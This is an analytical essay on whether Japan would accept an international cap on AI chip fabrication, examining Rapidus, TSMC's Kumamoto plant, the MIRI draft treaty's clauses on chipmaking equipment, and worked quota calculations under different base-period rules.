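# Would Japan accept a cap on AI chip production? Rapidus, Kumamoto and Tokyo's bargaining stance

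## Japan's place in chipmaking and the idea of a fabrication cap

Japan supplies much of the machinery and materials used in the world's chip factories, but it does not make the most advanced logic chips (which process data rather than store it) in commercial volume. Its government is spending trillions of yen to change that. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022, aims to mass-produce such chips in Hokkaido from 2027, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has opened a subsidised plant in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu. Some proposals for slowing AI development would limit how many AI chips the world may produce. If countries negotiated such a limit, Tokyo would have to decide whether to sign an agreement that could fix each country's share before Japan's newest factories have produced much.

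### From design to finished chip

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to train or run AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Many companies that design accelerators own no factories. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, traces an Nvidia accelerator through the supply chain. Engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, supplied mainly by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and Nvidia then sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others.

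The foundry's factory, or fab, builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film called photoresist, project a pattern onto it, etch that pattern into the material underneath and clean the surface. They repeat these steps for each layer. Cutting up the finished wafer yields the logic dies that do the accelerator's computing. The industry usually states a fab's capacity in wafers per month.

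Different companies make the memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed close to the processor so that data moves quickly between them. In the last main step, packaging, a manufacturer joins the logic dies and the HBM stacks on a common base. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's version of this packaging, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

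Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, in nanometres. The number once related to a length on the chip but no longer does. In the 2 nm generation, neighbouring transistor gates are about 45 nm apart. A newer node packs more transistors into the same area and uses less power for the same work. In 2026 the most advanced nodes in volume production, known as the leading edge, are 3 nm and 2 nm. Fabs print the finest layers at these nodes with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which reportedly cost ¥20–30 billion each (Akabane 2026, *Japan’s Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry*).

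Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel have the technology to produce frontier chips on a commercial scale, according to *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025). TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, according to CNAS. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which funds the national chip programme, puts their market shares at 57% for South Korea's SK Hynix, 35% for the American company Micron and 8% for Samsung in its 2025 paper on the future direction of its chip and digital strategy (*半導体・デジタル産業戦略の今後の方向性*).

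### Strong in equipment and materials, absent at the leading edge

The same METI paper breaks the industry down by product, and the spread in Japan's position is very wide.

| Product | Japanese firms' share of the world market |
|---|---|
| Photoresist | about 78% (2023) |
| Silicon wafers | about 53% (2023) |
| Image sensors | 49.5% (Sony alone) |
| Chipmaking equipment of all types | 28% (2023) |
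| Microcontrollers | 15.5% (Renesas alone) |
| NAND flash, used for storage | 14.9% (Kioxia alone) |
| HBM | none |
| Foundry services | none among the four leaders; a dash stands beside Rapidus |

METI acknowledges that Japan's high shares of the chip equipment business are in the smaller markets. Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese equipment maker, has 85% of the market for machines that apply and develop photoresist, but that market was worth only about ¥420 billion in 2023. The market for lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern, was worth about ¥3.6 trillion, and ASML took 91% of it. METI also says that Japan is weak in lithography, film deposition and etching, and that its overall share of the equipment market shrank between 2021 and 2023.

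Sales are a poor guide to leverage, though. As Marciniak points out about materials in general, losing the supply of a cheap chemical can stop a fab if no other supplier meets the purity standard and a replacement needs months of testing. Anyone designing a scheme to restrict advanced chipmaking through its inputs would therefore want Japan to take part, whether or not Rapidus succeeds.

Japan lags in logic chips. Its companies' own logic technology stalled at around 40 nm, roughly the standard of 2010. According to Akabane, the most advanced process they ever put into production was on a 32 nm line that Panasonic opened in 2010 and later sold. METI's *半導体・デジタル産業戦略* (2024) shows that in 2022, fabs in Taiwan, the United States, South Korea and Ireland made all the world's logic chips below 10 nm, about 60% of them in Taiwan, while Japan had 18% of capacity in the old 40–90 nm range. TSMC's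 first Kumamoto plant has since brought 12–28 nm production to Japan. Those nodes are useful for cars and consumer electronics but are several generations behind what a current AI accelerator needs.

### The fall from half the market

Japanese companies' share of world chip sales fell from 50.3% in 1988 to 10.0% in 2019, according to METI's *半導体戦略（概略）* (2021), the outline of the strategy that began the ministry's current effort. A chart in that paper extends the decline into the future and suggests the share could fall to almost zero. The ministry's 2025 paper, with data through 2024, shows a further fall to 7%. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan had 84 chip factories, more than any other country, but still imported 64% of its semiconductors because too few of those factories made high-end products.

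Japan's lead in chipmaking rested on DRAM, of which its firms made roughly 80% in 1987. METI lists trade friction with the United States first among the reasons Japan lost that lead. The 1986 US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips and pressed Tokyo to double foreign companies' share of its home market to 20%. The agreement did not bind Korean producers, so they could undersell Japanese firms. Negrine and colleagues add that a rising yen made matters worse after 1985. Japanese firms had also specialised in durable, high-quality memory for mainframe computers. When cheap memory for personal computers became the main business in the 1990s, Samsung and other Korean firms took that market.

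Other explanations concern how Japanese companies were organised. TSMC, founded in 1987, showed that a firm could specialise in manufacturing and spread the cost of a fab over many customers, but the big Japanese electronics groups kept both design and production in-house. The government tried to fix this. In 2001 it put more than $300 million into a shared foundry for 11 companies, and in 2005 it urged Hitachi, Toshiba and Renesas to build another, which the three judged unworkable and dropped the following year. *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the habit of joint projects eventually did harm by making the companies' technology too alike.

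METI also attributes the decline of Japan's chip industry to weak demand from a domestic economy that was slow to go digital, and to an insistence on developing everything in Japan. The ministry adds that Japan invested too little after its asset bubble burst, while South Korea, Taiwan and China subsidised their producers.

Trade friction can hardly explain a decline that was still going on in 2024. The failure to adapt to the foundry model probably explains more of it, at least in logic chips. But the ministry that would advise on any new limit on chip production lists an earlier agreement with Washington among the causes of Japan's decline, and that history would very likely influence its advice.

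### What a fabrication cap would limit

A fabrication cap is an agreed limit on how many AI chips fabs may produce in a given period, either worldwide or country by country. No government has adopted one. A cap would need a definition of the chips it covers, a unit for counting them and a rule for dividing the total. The unit could be finished accelerators, their total computing power or the wafers used to make them. The simplest way to divide the total is to give each producer a share based on its output or capacity in some past years, called the base period. Rapidus could well be a latecomer, meaning a producer whose leading-edge output begins only after the base period.

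The American company Micron makes DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, at a Hiroshima plant it bought from the bankrupt Japanese company Elpida. A cap would count those wafers as Japanese if it went by territory, but as American if it went by company.

A fabrication cap limits the total number of chips made, unlike two restrictions that are easily confused with it. A limit on training runs restricts what developers do with existing chips, for example by setting a ceiling on the computation that goes into a single model. It binds AI companies and affects fabs only if their customers then order less. An export control, such as the licence requirement that Japan placed on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023, restricts who may receive a product. World output can still rise under an export control, and a seller who loses one customer may find another. A fabrication cap would first hurt the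 countries that make chips. It would probably also hurt Japan's equipment and materials companies, since fabs that may not expand have less reason to order machines, but how much they lost would depend on how many of those orders are for making AI chips.

A cap also differs from the current shortage. CNAS describes AI chip production in 2026 as "effectively capped by how much a few, cautious companies have invested". New fabs take two to four years to build, and customers have already booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028. This is a very good market for a newcomer because every extra wafer has a potential buyer. Under a binding cap, the newcomer's extra wafers would have to come out of someone else's allowance.

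As of December 2026, official discussion is far from a fabrication cap. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's "Trump warns against robust regulations..." (November 2026). The more detailed plans come from industry. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, set out a plan that would require waits between generations of models and let governments block risky training. Both measures would limit developers rather than fabs.

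### Three possible answers

The Japanese government is not known to have commented on a fabrication cap, so any view of what it would do has to be inferred from its interests and past conduct. It might refuse, accept with conditions, or do whatever Washington does.

The natural guess is that Japan would refuse a cap, because it is spending heavily to escape the position a cap would freeze it in. That guess would be stronger if Tokyo turned out to see leading-edge production as a matter of national security, worth having even at a loss, and if it kept funding Rapidus despite missed targets. The government's sales goal partly supports the guess. In March 2026 it set a target of ¥40 trillion in annual sales of Japanese-made chips by 2040, up from roughly ¥8 trillion now, according to Reuters' *Japan targets fivefold rise in domestically made chip sales by 2040* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's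 *Japan aims to sell 8 times more chips in 2040* (2026) measures the increase from 2020 and puts it at eightfold. But the target covers domestically produced chips in general, including image sensors and flash memory, so a cap on AI accelerators alone would make it harder to reach without ruling it out.

Tokyo might instead agree to a cap in exchange for a quota reserved for Rapidus, a later base period, or compensation for lost equipment sales. Earlier cases in which Japan accepted a costly restriction and got exemptions written into it would support this answer. Evidence that Rapidus is struggling to win customers against TSMC would also support it, because a guaranteed share of a limited market could then be worth more to the company than the freedom to compete. Japan has almost no industry that uses 2 nm chips today, and Akabane expects Rapidus to sell mainly to the United States, so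 a cap would hurt Japanese industry at large less than the amount of public money involved suggests.

The remaining possibility is that Tokyo has no independent position and would follow the United States into a cap or stay out alongside it. Because Washington is hostile to strong regulation, following it today would mean staying out. Earlier decisions would support this view if Japan introduced controls soon after the United States did, covered the same goods, and gave way when Washington later asked for more. Delays, or measures narrower than Washington wanted, would count against it. Rapidus also depends on process technology licensed from IBM, which gives Washington further leverage.

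If Japan and the United States signed a cap on the same day, outsiders might be unable to tell whether Japan was following Washington or had accepted on terms of its own. Provisions that only Japan had reason to ask for would point to the second. Tokyo's response if a later American president withdrew would also show the difference.

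## How a cap would treat a producer that has not yet started

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed text available on limiting AI chip production. It was published in November 2025 by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to prevent the creation of AI systems far more capable than people. It is a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The treaty would ban large training runs, move AI chips into monitored data centres and put chip factories under inspection. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it is missing. But the draft specifies who may buy chipmaking machines and who decides, which are the questions that matter most to a company still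 equipping its fab.

### What the draft would do to fabs

Under Article VI, an international staff called the Coalition Technical Body would monitor AI chip plants and their key inputs from fabrication onwards, including logic dies, HBM, testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors would track each new chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. Any plant where tracking was impossible or not yet in place would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body approved the arrangements.

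This rule alone need not hurt Rapidus. A company still fitting out its fab can plan for inspectors more cheaply than an old plant can adapt to them, and according to the commentary, the International Atomic Energy Agency already issues guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are easier to inspect. The governance could be a problem, however, because the technical body answers to an Executive Council, and any Council member can veto the body's decisions, presumably including a decision to let a new plant start.

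Under paragraph 7 of the draft, the Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". Such limits should leave room for replacing old chips and for modest expansion in approved uses. The draft does not impose a cap itself. It gives no figure and no rule for dividing a total among countries or companies, so any estimate of Rapidus's quota is an inference.

Article VIII could matter just as much to a latecomer. It restricts research into better AI chip fabrication and more efficient chip designs. This might help Rapidus, because TSMC could no longer move on to the next node while Rapidus was learning to make the current one. But it might also stop Rapidus from ever catching up, if the restriction covered work on raising yields or joint development with IBM. The technical body would classify restricted research as either "controlled", which may continue under review, or "prohibited".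 The effect on Rapidus would depend a good deal on how the body classified process development for a 2 nm line.

### When Rapidus would need Beijing's consent

Under Paragraph 4, sales of AI chips between member countries carry a presumption of approval, but each sale of AI chip manufacturing equipment needs the consensus of the Executive Council. The Council has to assess the risk that the receiving country will divert the machine or leave the agreement.

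The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, so either could block a sale. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says the Council would consist of those two "initially and perhaps ultimately". Scher and colleagues leave open the possibility of adding states with "specific leverage over AI development", which describes Japan's equipment industry quite well. Without a seat, Japan could attend discussions by invitation and recommend amendments, but could not vote. The two members could amend the whole agreement by themselves.

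If Japan joined on those terms, Rapidus would need Beijing's consent for every covered machine that arrived after the agreement took effect. That would include EUV machines from ASML and, because the clause applies to transfers "within or between Parties", Tokyo Electron machines moved from one Japanese prefecture to another. Machines already in Hokkaido would not need consent, which gives a latecomer a strong reason to take delivery early. If the Council blocked an order, Japan's complaint would go back to the Council, which also handles disputes.

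The number of machines the clause covers depends on how the draft defines AI chip equipment. The draft includes equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, such as lithography, deposition, etching and measurement tools, and leaves the full list to an annex. A 2 nm line can make phone processors or AI accelerators on largely the same machines. Equipment for non-AI chips would move freely between members, so Rapidus could in principle order any machines it wanted by promising to make no accelerators, provided the Council believed the promise. If the annex listed machines by type, it would probably include any that were good enough for 2 nm production.

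Staying outside would be worse, because non-members face a presumption of denial for both AI chips and the equipment to make them. If the Netherlands and the United States had joined, Rapidus could expect no more EUV machines and no American tools. The draft also reserves AI chip manufacturing for members and authorises action against outsiders who work towards superintelligence, starting with sanctions and extending to sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. According to the commentary, being able to make chips without facing such a response is an incentive to join.

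Japan also could not easily join, wait and see, and then leave. A departing country must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment. The draft defines "advanced" chips as those made at 28 nm or smaller, so the clause would cover TSMC's first Kumamoto plant as well as Rapidus.

### The same clause and Japan's own exports

Japan sells far more chipmaking equipment than Rapidus will ever buy, and paragraph 4 would also apply to those sales. Beijing could block Tokyo Electron from selling a photoresist coater to an Intel plant in Arizona that made AI chips, and Washington could block a sale to a customer in Shanghai. At present, METI decides on export licences under Japanese law. Under the draft, Tokyo could still refuse a sale but could no longer approve one by itself.

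Japan's equipment sales to TSMC's plants in Taiwan would raise a further difficulty, because Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty that China helps to run. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Japan's equipment trade with the world's largest maker of AI chips would then depend on Taiwan's separate commitment.

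The rules are less strict for materials than for equipment. The consensus rule names equipment, while photoresist and silicon wafers, Japan's strongest products, would at most count among the "key inputs" that the technical body monitors.

All this makes the draft harder for Japan to accept than a plain production limit. Even a country with no ambition to make leading-edge chips might object to a Chinese veto over its equipment sales, and Japan both sells the equipment and wants to make the chips. The authors would probably answer that governments will renegotiate the details. They take no position on which countries should sit on the Council, and they expect each state's bargaining strength to settle the matter. But the principle that Washington and Beijing must agree to transfers of machines is deliberate.

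### Why the authors restrict machines more than chips

An accelerator is useful for a few years, but a fab can produce new ones for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join the agreement, build a chip industry with other members' machines and then leave. They justify the production limits in paragraph 7 by arguing that spare chipmaking capacity would speed up a "breakout", an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can intervene. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has an earlier version of the argument about chipmaking machines.

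Another reason is that a supply chain run by a handful of companies is easier to monitor. In *The Closing Window*, also written for MIRI, Barnett (2026) calls this concentration "a governance asset" and wants governments to protect it now, before any treaty exists. He recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to stop fabrication from spreading to more states. At a minimum, he says, governments should send such equipment only to places likely to comply with a later inspection regime.

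Japan would easily pass that minimum test, since it has a long record with nuclear inspectors and is an American ally. Rapidus fits the broader recommendation less well, because a leading-edge foundry in Hokkaido would add Japan to the countries that make frontier chips. That would make monitoring slightly harder even if Japan never broke a rule. But a large, publicly subsidised and heavily reported fab in a friendly country should be among the easiest in the world to inspect, and the breakout argument applies much more strongly to a government that might actually withdraw.

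The MIRI paper considers a ban on all new AI chips only as a fallback, in case monitoring or the prevention of smuggling proves impossible. A ban would lengthen the breakout time, but the world would lose the benefit of chips that run existing, permitted AI services. The paper therefore favors continued production under inspection. Japan could then make AI chips in its existing plants, but it would have no right to the machines for a new plant.

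### Other ways to limit output

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Six would track chip production, but only two, including the MIRI draft, would cap it.

The other, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), would put Japan in a much better position. Countries or blocs would set production quotas for their own manufacturers and coordinate through an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". The paper's examples are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China. METI would presumably allocate Japan's quota, so Rapidus would be dealing with the ministry that funds it.

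The paper's two models are the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly production quotas for controlled drugs, which are based on projected legitimate use, and OPEC's coordination of its members' oil output. The difference matters to a latecomer because a quota based on expected demand can make room for a new factory, while a producers' club has to find that room among members who would each like to keep their share. Japan would join such a club with large equipment sales but almost no leading-edge output. The proposal would also reach further into Japan's supply chain than the MIRI draft's consensus rule does, because its register of critical items includes specialty photoresists and the blanks for EUV masks.

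In an earlier MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest that an agreement could enforce a limit through inspections to check that a fab makes no more than a maximum number of chips, or only authorised designs. They rate this as needing significant further work. They think a shutdown would be easier to verify, because satellite images and electricity use would show whether the fab was running. They also outline a Chip Production Moratorium, a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. Nobody would have to divide a quota under a moratorium, but it would still affect producers unequally. TSMC would stop after years of profitable sales and could restart later with an experienced workforce, while Rapidus would stop before earning back any of the public money in its fab.

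An agreement among chip-producing allies would suit Japan best. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would deny state-of-the-art AI chips to countries without approved safeguards. Belfield names Japan, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea among the few states whose companies control the supply chain. The agreement would restrict who may buy chips but not how many its members make, so Rapidus could grow under it. Belfield expects critics to attack it, as they attack the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for unfairly dividing the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. Japan would be in the first group under this agreement, but the MIRI draft could put it in the second, at least for new fabs.

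### The base-period problem

The natural way to divide a capped total is by past output. Sales records and customs data show what each company made, and nobody can inflate the figures afterward. Incumbents, whose consent any cap needs, also lose least under this method. But a company that has not yet sold a chip would get no share, however good its technology turns out to be.

Counting installed capacity is better for a newcomer, which gets credit for machines that have not yet made anything saleable. Inspectors can also count machines. But companies would see the agreement coming and rush to install equipment before the counting date, adding to the capacity the cap was meant to contain.

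Counting capacity under construction would help a latecomer most, but it would be the hardest rule to police, because someone would have to decide whether a fab counts once its owner has poured the foundations, ordered the tools or obtained a budget. Every producer with expansion plans would ask for the same treatment, so the latecomer would lose part of its gain.

A half-equipped fab would invite a dispute over whether it was finished, much like the one Japan had over the battleship Mutsu. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for numerical limits. It took existing fleets as its starting point and allowed Japan three-fifths of the American or British tonnage in capital ships. The American proposal listed the Mutsu as unfinished and therefore due for scrapping. Japan insisted that the ship was complete and, after a long argument at the conference, kept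 it.

### A worked example

A rough calculation shows how much hangs on the choice of rule. It starts with the number of accelerator dies that fit on a wafer 300 mm across. For a die of area A, in square millimetres, a common approximation is:

gross dies ≈ π × 150² / A − π × 300 / √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A large accelerator die measures about 800 mm², close to the most that current lithography machines can print in one exposure. For a die this size, the formula gives 88.4 − 23.6, or 64 whole dies.

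Some of them will not work. Assume a yield of 50%, which leaves 32 good dies per wafer. Assume also that Rapidus runs 6,000 wafers per month at first and 25,000 once the fab is full. Both volumes are assumptions for the sake of the example, not confirmed plans. If every wafer carried accelerator dies and each accelerator used one die, yearly output would be:

- at 6,000 wafers per month: 6,000 × 12 × 32 ≈ 2.3 million accelerators
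- at 25,000 wafers per month: 25,000 × 12 × 32 = 9.6 million accelerators

These figures are upper limits, because real customers would order other chips as well, some accelerators use two large dies, and Rapidus would depend on foreign companies for HBM. Even so, a full fab could at most add nearly half as many chips every year as the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that now exist worldwide, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

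People who fear breakout would care about even a small fab. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and calculates that sixteen Nvidia H100 accelerators would need two years to reach that limit. At 6,000 wafers a month, a fab's monthly output is 192,000 accelerators. If each only matched an H100 and ran as efficiently, they would reach the limit in about an hour and a half.

Suppose governments cap world production of AI chips at its current level of 50,000 wafers per month, and each producer receives a share of the cap in proportion to whatever the rule counts. The incumbents' figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. They produce 50,000 wafers of AI chips per month, have installed capacity for the same amount, and have capacity for another 25,000 under construction. Rapidus has sold nothing, has installed machines for 6,000 wafers per month, and is building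 capacity for the remaining 19,000.

| Rule | What counts for Rapidus | World total under the rule | Rapidus's share | Quota, wafers per month | Accelerators per year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past output | 0 | 50,000 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Installed capacity | 6,000 | 56,000 | 10.7% | about 5,400 | about 2.1 million |
| Installed capacity plus construction | 25,000 | 100,000 | 25% | 12,500 | 4.8 million |

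Even under the most generous rule, half of the finished fab would sit idle. If the cap were based on installed capacity, the fab could produce about a fifth of its planned volume. Under the past-output rule, a longer base period would hardly help. If the agreement averaged output over three years, and Rapidus had produced nothing in two of them and 6,000 wafers per month in the third, its share would be just under 4%.

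Japan could not simply demand the rule it likes best, because of how much output the incumbents would lose. They make 50,000 wafers per month before the cap. Counting construction would cut that to 37,500, a loss of a quarter, mostly in Taiwan. The installed-capacity rule would cut it by about 11%, and the past-output rule would not cut it at all.

It also matters whether the quota counts wafers or finished chips, because new fabs usually begin with poor yields. If only 30% of its dies worked, a quota of 5,400 wafers per month would limit Rapidus to about 1.2 million accelerators a year instead of 2.1 million. A quota on finished chips would let the company make up for some of the bad dies by running more wafers, up to the capacity of its machines.

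A tighter cap would reduce the number of chips in every share. The stated aim in paragraph 7 of the MIRI draft is replacement and modest expansion. If we also assume that the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count wear out evenly over five years, replacement alone would take about 4 million chips a year worldwide. A 25% share of that would be 1 million accelerators a year, or some 2,600 wafers per month, roughly a tenth of the fab's full capacity.

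Rapidus would not necessarily have to close if it received a small quota or none. The cap in the MIRI draft covers only AI chips, and Belfield, drawing on earlier work with colleagues, estimates that state-of-the-art AI chips are less than 1% of all chips made on processes below 7 nm. That figure dates from 2024 and counts chips rather than wafers, so it understates how much fab capacity AI chips use. Rapidus could still try to sell chips for phones, computers and ordinary servers. But it might not win enough of those customers from TSMC, and a cap would make winning them harder because incumbents with idle lines would be seeking the same orders.

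Equipment may limit Rapidus more than its quota does. Suppose the agreement counted capacity under construction, as Japan would want, and gave Rapidus a quota of 12,500 wafers per month. Rapidus would still have machines for only 6,000. If the MIRI draft's equipment clause applied, either Washington or Beijing could refuse it the machines needed to produce the other 6,500.

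## Why Tokyo wants a leading-edge fab of its own

How hard Tokyo would fight a small quota depends on why it is paying for the fab. Ryosei Akazawa, the METI minister, called Rapidus "a national endeavor that cannot afford to fail" in *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (METI, 2025), and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi used much the same words on X in February 2026. The government is acting on a worry about supply, a forecast of demand and a doctrine about Japan's place in the world economy, and a cap would undermine some of these reasons more than others.

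### Taiwan, and a country ten years behind

In Takenaka and Nishikawa's *Japan's New Semiconductor Offensive*, Nishikawa Kazumi recalls that METI began to discuss economic security in earnest in 2019, at first without chips particularly in mind. The chip strategy followed in 2021. METI's *Outline of Semiconductor Revitalization Strategy in Japan* (2024) divides it into three steps. Japan would secure factories for the chips it needs now, develop 2 nm technology with American partners, and then work on later techniques such as replacing electrical wiring with optical links. TSMC's Kumamoto plants belong to the first step and Rapidus to the second.

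The outline puts Japan ten years behind the rest of the world in logic chips. Japanese firms stopped at flat transistors and missed the next design, the FinFET, in which current runs through a raised fin. At 2 nm the industry is changing design again, to transistors whose gate surrounds the channel on every side. METI calls this a "drastic technology change", and it is probably the best time for a newcomer to enter, since the leaders also have to learn the new design. But TSMC began volume production at 2 nm at the end of 2025, about two years before Rapidus plans to.

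In its April 2026 chip roadmap, METI lists the conflict between the United States and China among the risks to its plans. A war or blockade around Taiwan could cut off Japan's supply of processors for phones and data centres, and no fab in Japan could replace them. A working 2 nm line in Hokkaido would at least let Japan make the most urgent designs, but customers would have to prepare beforehand because redesigning a chip for a different foundry takes time.

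The protection would be incomplete, because Rapidus would still depend on ASML, IBM and foreign makers of HBM. METI's advisory council considered this weakness when it reviewed the company's plan in November 2025. According to METI, Rapidus intends to identify materials that could become chokepoints, stockpile them in nearby warehouses and find more than one supplier. These measures would help in a short disruption, but Rapidus would still need ASML's engineers during a long one.

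### Self-reliant and indispensable

Japanese officials usually make the security argument in terms of autonomy and indispensability. Autonomy means that Japan can obtain essential goods without depending on a supplier that might fail or apply pressure. Indispensability means that other countries depend on Japan for something they cannot easily get elsewhere, which gives them a reason to keep trading with Japan and to protect it. The draft Japan Growth Strategy of June 2026 lists securing both among its five principles for choosing investments. It also describes AI and high-performance chips as directly affecting national security and determining Japan's national power.

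Rapidus fits the doctrine's goal of autonomy better than its goal of indispensability. Japan is already indispensable in photoresist, but a small new foundry would be one more supplier in a business that TSMC dominates. Rapidus could become indispensable if foreign companies designed important chips around its process and had nowhere else to take them. That would require large, regular orders, whereas autonomy requires only a working fab with enough business to keep running.

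The economic argument also depends on volume. Satoshi Nohara (2024), a senior METI official, argued that Japan must capture the growing world demand for advanced chips, which it also needs to develop generative AI at home and build an industry around uses such as cars. METI's newer papers put more weight on "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and factory machines. Robots often have to react faster than a distant data centre can reply, so they need fast, efficient processors on board. Japan has strong makers of robots, cars, sensors and control chips, and METI wants them to start from what a machine has to do and work out which chips it requires. The ministry expects the world market for AI robots to reach about ¥60 trillion by 2040.

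One objection is that Japan has hardly any industry that uses 2 nm chips. METI accepts that domestic demand is weak and proposes to create it by subsidising chip design and promoting AI services that run on advanced processors. It is much less certain than METI's market forecasts suggest that Japanese robots will need large numbers of 2 nm chips rather than cheaper ones from an older node.

Akazawa made the fullest public case for a domestic fab in April 2026, at the opening of a Rapidus analysis centre in Chitose, the Hokkaido city where the company's fab stands. According to METI, he said that bringing AI into every industry requires 2 nm chips, and that it is very important for Japan to produce them itself, creating national wealth and contributing to the world. He called the project absolutely necessary for Japan to remain prosperous.

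### What Rapidus plans to sell

METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, a summary of Rapidus's approved plan, puts the start of 2 nm production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028). A new generation would follow every two or three years, first 1.4 nm and then 1.0 nm.

Rapidus plans to compete with TSMC on speed rather than volume, aiming at customers who want custom chips quickly. It would process wafers one at a time at every step, where other fabs handle some steps in batches, and move them between machines with a new transport system. The company expects this to shorten the time between a design and a finished chip and to produce more data for correcting faults. It estimates that world supply of 2 nm wafers will fall 10–30% short of demand in fiscal 2030, and METI says other sources report a similar gap.

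Rapidus wants to start with customers that design custom chips for AI data centres and expand later into chips for cars and robots, so a cap on AI accelerators would close or narrow its first market. It could try to move straight to the second, but the demand METI describes there is largely demand that Japan has yet to create.

Rapidus plans to use profits from each chip generation to help pay for the next. Its plan has operating cash flow turning positive around fiscal 2029, an operating profit around fiscal 2030, and cash flow after investment turning positive around fiscal 2031, when the company also hopes to list its shares. If a quota held down 2 nm sales, Rapidus would have less to spend on 1.4 nm and fall further behind.

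### Four years of public money

Eight companies founded Rapidus in August 2022: Denso, Kioxia, MUFG Bank, NEC, NTT, SoftBank, Sony and Toyota. Together they put in ¥7.3 billion, a trivial sum for a leading-edge chipmaker. METI chose Rapidus for a state research programme that November, and public money has paid for nearly everything since.

Most of it has come as payment for commissioned research. METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026), the announcement of that year's aid, gives the ceiling for each fiscal year:

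| Fiscal year | Ceiling on research support |
|---|---|
| 2022 | ¥70 billion |
| 2023 | ¥260 billion |
| 2024 | ¥590 billion |
| 2025 | ¥802.5 billion |
| 2026 | ¥631.5 billion |
| Total | ¥2,354 billion |

The state research agency NEDO owns Rapidus's factory and equipment and leases them to the company. Rapidus was supposed to buy them by fiscal 2027. The government now intends to hand them over in exchange for shares, according to TrendForce's *Japan Reportedly Adding ¥1 Trillion in Rapidus Support as It Targets FY2030* (2025), citing the newspaper Nikkei.

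Research contracts cannot easily pay for a commercial production line, so in 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, revised the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing. The revised law lets the state buy shares in a chipmaker through the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under METI. The ministry invited applications that autumn and selected Rapidus on 21 November.

The first share purchase followed in February 2026, when the IPA invested ¥100 billion and 32 companies added ¥167.6 billion, well above the ¥130 billion that METI had expected from them. Rapidus (2026) names Canon, Fujitsu, Honda and IBM's Japanese subsidiary among the investors, along with several banks. One of those banks, the Development Bank of Japan, is linked to the government, so the companies' contribution was not entirely private money. Even so, the round showed that large Japanese companies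 would invest at least modest sums in the project.

The IPA invested another ¥150 billion in June. In October METI disclosed plans to invest a further ¥400 billion, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026), which cites the Jiji news agency. The ministry would put in ¥150 billion in each of fiscal 2027 and 2028 and ¥100 billion in fiscal 2029, bringing the state's share purchases to ¥650 billion. The investment is meant to help Rapidus attract lenders. The company wants to borrow about ¥2 trillion from commercial banks, according to Kwon (2026), in *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토*, and needs enough capital of its own before they will lend.

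### Why the published totals differ

Press reports put the government's support at ¥2.454 trillion, about ¥2.6 trillion or ¥2.9 trillion. The largest figure is the oldest, which makes it look as if support had shrunk. The totals actually agree once research money, shares and plans are separated:

| Component, in billions of yen | Jiji Press, April 2026 | TechNews, June 2026 | TrendForce, November 2025 |
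|---|---|---|---|
| Research support, fiscal 2022–26 | 2,354 | 2,354 | 2,354 |
| Shares bought in February 2026 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shares bought in June 2026 | – | 150 | 150 |
| Research support planned for fiscal 2027 | – | – | about 300 |
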